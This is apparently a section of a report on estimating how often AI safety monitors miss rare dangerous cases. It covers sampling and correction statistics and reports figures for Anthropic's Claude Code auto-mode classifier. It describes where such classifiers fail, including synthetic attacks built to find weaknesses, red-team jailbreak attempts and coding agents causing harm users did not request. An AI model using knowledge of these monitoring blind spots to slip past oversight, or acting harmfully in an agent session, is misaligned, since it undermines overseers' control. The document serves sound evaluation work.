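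Sampling by score band can make estimates much more precise when the scores are informative. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages in notes from interviews with firms. Over 1,000 repeated samples, plain sampling and sampling by score band both correctly estimated an average detection rate of about 95%, but the spread of the estimates was 0.034 with plain sampling and 0.014 with score bands. Paragraphs that scored below 0.6 were very rarely about wages, so the classifier could miss only a few wage paragraphs in that range.

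Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divide the data into groups, called strata. Within each stratum, they give likely errors a higher chance of being picked, then weight the picked examples as above. On images of handwritten digits, with 100 labels, this cut the mean squared error of the estimated error rate to a ninth of what plain random sampling gave. On breast cancer data, picking likely errors without strata did slightly worse than random sampling, because the scores matched the errors poorly. Adding strata made it 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling. On a second dataset of digits, however, sampling without strata was clearly better.

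Their method gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size. In the example, the high-scoring group would get only 18 of the 2,000 labels. That may be fine for estimating an overall error rate, but an operator looking for rare misses needs to give the high-scoring group a much larger share. Berlin and Swanda did something like this. For each category, they took 200 suspected violations and 1,000 likely negatives, then reweighted the results to match production traffic. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) notes that very few methods address rare categories with a very small labelling budget.

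### Correcting a model's verdicts with a few labels

A strong language model can read far more transcripts than human reviewers can, but it makes mistakes of its own, and averaging its verdicts over more transcripts doesn't remove them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a small labelled sample to measure the model's bias and subtract it:

estimate = (1/N) Σⱼ f(x̃ⱼ) − (1/n) Σᵢ [f(xᵢ) − yᵢ].

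Here f is the model's verdict (1 for dangerous, 0 for harmless), the x̃ⱼ are N unlabelled transcripts, the xᵢ are n labelled ones, and yᵢ is the reviewer's label for xᵢ. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the "difference estimator".

Suppose reviewers label 2,000 random transcripts and find 20 dangerous ones, a base rate of 1%. A language model flags 29 of the same 2,000, so it overstates the base rate by 9 in 2,000, or 0.45 percentage points. It then flags 1.40% of 100,000 unlabelled transcripts. The corrected estimate of their base rate is 1.40 − 0.45 = 0.95%.

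The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 √(s²_{f−y}/n + s²_f/N),

where s²_{f−y} is the variance of the model's errors and s²_f the variance of its verdicts. In the example it runs from 0.62% to 1.28%. The labels alone give 0.56% to 1.44%, and reviewers would need about 1.7 times as many labels to narrow that interval to the same width.

The gain depends on how the model's error rate compares with the base rate. When danger is rare, s²_{f−y} is roughly the share of transcripts on which the model and the reviewers disagree, and the variance of the labels is roughly the base rate. The method therefore helps only if the model disagrees with the reviewers less often than danger occurs. In the example, they disagree on 0.55% of transcripts and 1% are dangerous, so the method helps. If one transcript in 10,000 were dangerous, the model would have to disagree with the reviewers on fewer than one in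 10,000 for the method to help.

With a worse model, the interval can be wider than the one from labels alone, as *PPI++* (2023) points out. Its remedy is to multiply every verdict by a number λ:

estimate = (λ/N) Σⱼ f(x̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ − λf(xᵢ)].

With λ = 1, this is the original formula, and with λ = 0 it ignores the model. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the model is biased, and that a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as the labels alone. In the example, the best λ is about 0.64, which lowers the standard error from 0.17 to 0.14 percentage points, compared with 0.22 for labels alone. The method still helps little when danger is very rare. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a model that catches 90% of dangerous transcripts and flags 0.5% of harmless ones would narrow the interval by less than 1%,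 even with the best λ.

Angelopoulos and colleagues make no assumption about how the model works, but their basic method requires the labelled and unlabelled transcripts to come from the same population. If reviewers label only flagged transcripts, the correction captures the model's bias only on those transcripts, and verification bias returns. The model must also not have been trained on the labelled sample, or its errors on that sample will be misleadingly small.

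The interval formula needs a reasonable number of disagreements between the model and the reviewers too. If they happen to agree on all 2,000 labels, the estimated variance of the errors is zero and the interval is far too narrow. Angelopoulos and colleagues also provide intervals that are valid for small samples.

To estimate the number of misses, the operator can apply the method to only the unflagged transcripts. The detector's yes-or-no verdict is "harmless" for all of these, so it adds no information beyond the labels. The verdicts therefore have to come from a different model or from the detector's raw scores.

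### Estimates without any labels

Some methods try to predict accuracy on new data without labelling any of it. Garg and colleagues use average thresholded confidence, which sets a confidence threshold on old data and counts how many new examples fall below it. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the agreement between classifiers, the share of inputs on which two of them give the same verdict.

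They studied hundreds of neural networks on more than 20 benchmarks, mostly of images. On many of these, accuracy on new data follows a straight line when plotted against accuracy on old data, once both have gone through Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function. The agreement between pairs of networks follows nearly the same line, so the method can find the line from agreement and use it to predict accuracy:

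1. Train many networks on the same task.
2. Measure how often each pair agrees on the old data and on the new data.
3. Fit the line Φ⁻¹(new agreement) = a Φ⁻¹(old agreement) + b.
4. Put each network's accuracy on the old data into the same line to predict its accuracy on the new data.

For a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 photographs, the line estimated from agreement had slope a = 0.857 and intercept b = −0.205. A network with 95% accuracy on the old photographs should therefore have 88.6% accuracy on the new ones, since Φ(0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205) = 0.886. The line fitted to true accuracies gives 87.9%. Where the pattern held, the average error of the predictions was 2 percentage points or less.

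Accuracy did not follow a clear line for images of tumour tissue from new hospitals or for wildlife photographs from new cameras. Baek and colleagues found that agreement doesn't follow a clear line in these cases either, so a developer can see the warning sign without labels. The lines for agreement and accuracy matched only for neural networks, not for logistic regression or other simple classifiers. Many activation probes are logistic regressions, but they read a neural network's activations, and it is an open question whether the pattern holds for them.

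Even a 2-point error in estimated accuracy is far too large for detectors of rare events. In the example with a million transcripts, the detector makes 960 false alarms and about 500 misses, an overall error rate of 0.146%. If it missed every dangerous transcript, its error rate would be 0.150%. No estimate of overall accuracy could plausibly detect that difference, and estimating the miss rate separately would require knowing which transcripts are dangerous.

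Each method also rests on an assumption about the shift. Average thresholded confidence assumes that the relationship between confidence and correctness stays roughly the same, and *Agreement-on-the-Line* assumes that accuracy keeps following agreement. But several probes trained only on short prompts might all miss the same long attacks, which would make their agreement high even though their accuracy was low. Garg and colleagues proved that some such assumption is unavoidable, because the same inputs can go with different labels. At best, these methods can help an operator decide where to collect labels.

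### Inserting known dangers

If real dangers are too rare to measure how often the detector catches them, an operator can insert known dangerous cases into ordinary traffic and count how many raise an alert. The operator can insert as many cases as they like and knows for certain that each one is dangerous. The resulting detection rate applies to real dangers only to the extent that they resemble the inserted cases.

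Anthropic has done this for Claude Code, its coding agent. In "auto mode", the agent runs any command that a classifier doesn't block, without asking the user for permission. The classifier is a prompted language model rather than a detector trained on labelled examples, but its misses are just as hard to count. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or refused the agent's commands. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89%.

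| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier missed 6 of the 143 commands that testers refused (4.2%), but 116 of all 1,053 commands (11%), probably because the most obvious commands were easy for both the testers and the classifier to catch. For the same reason, any miss rate based on incidents that users report is likely to be too low.

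The 89% figure applies to commands chosen to be clearly dangerous. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands there were. If the testers saw only a few, the experiment provides much less evidence than 1,053 independent tests would.

Apollo Research used less obvious cases. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding runs and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which used them to change the classifier. The miss rate over all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but part of that improvement comes from attacks Anthropic had already seen. Among the attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old classifier also missed 12% of these unseen attacks, the new one would miss about 8%. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate on real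 traffic, because the attacks were designed to find the classifier's weaknesses.

### What developers have measured on live traffic

Developers have begun to publish figures from real use, but these figures are much more informative about false alarms than about misses. Cunningham and colleagues ran Anthropic's misuse detectors on production traffic for a month, from December 2025 to January 2026, in a shadow deployment, which scores traffic without acting on the results. The flag rate was 0.05%, so even if every flag was wrong, the false-alarm rate was only about 0.05%.

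The flag rate doesn't measure misses, since a detector that never raised an alert would have a flag rate of zero. To look for misses, Cunningham and colleagues used paid attackers, who made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability. That is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but it isn't a miss rate for real misuse, because the attackers were all trying to get answers to a fixed set of questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The count of vulnerabilities also includes only attacks that worked on most of those questions.

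Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives both kinds of error for an earlier version of the coding classifier:

| Data | Error measured | Fast first stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real commands and other actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real dangerous actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

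The miss rate was 17% on the real actions, three times the rate on the synthetic ones. The two sets contain different behaviour, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is a reason not to rely on synthetic cases alone. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". It is based on about nine misses among 52 actions, and its exact 95% confidence interval is 8% to 30%.

Even that figure may be too low. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The false-alarm rate is based on use by employees of an AI company, and customers may use the agent quite differently.

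Anthropic later compared harm in real customer sessions with and without auto mode. It used only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A language model graded each session and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions where users approved commands by hand and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

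Those percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so auto mode could have the lower percentage and still have a higher rate of harm across all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, the flagged harm would affect 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions. Harm in unflagged sessions would add an unknown amount to both figures.

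None of these figures comes from a labelled random sample of unflagged customer traffic, which an estimate of the live miss rate requires. In a two-stage system, reviewers can start with the actions that the first stage flagged and the second let through. The first stage of the coding classifier missed 6.6% of the real dangerous actions and the full system missed 17%, so about 60% of the misses were in this group. The group makes up only about 8% of traffic, so reviewers could sample it heavily. The other 40% of the misses are in the remaining traffic, where a labelled action is much less likely to be a miss.
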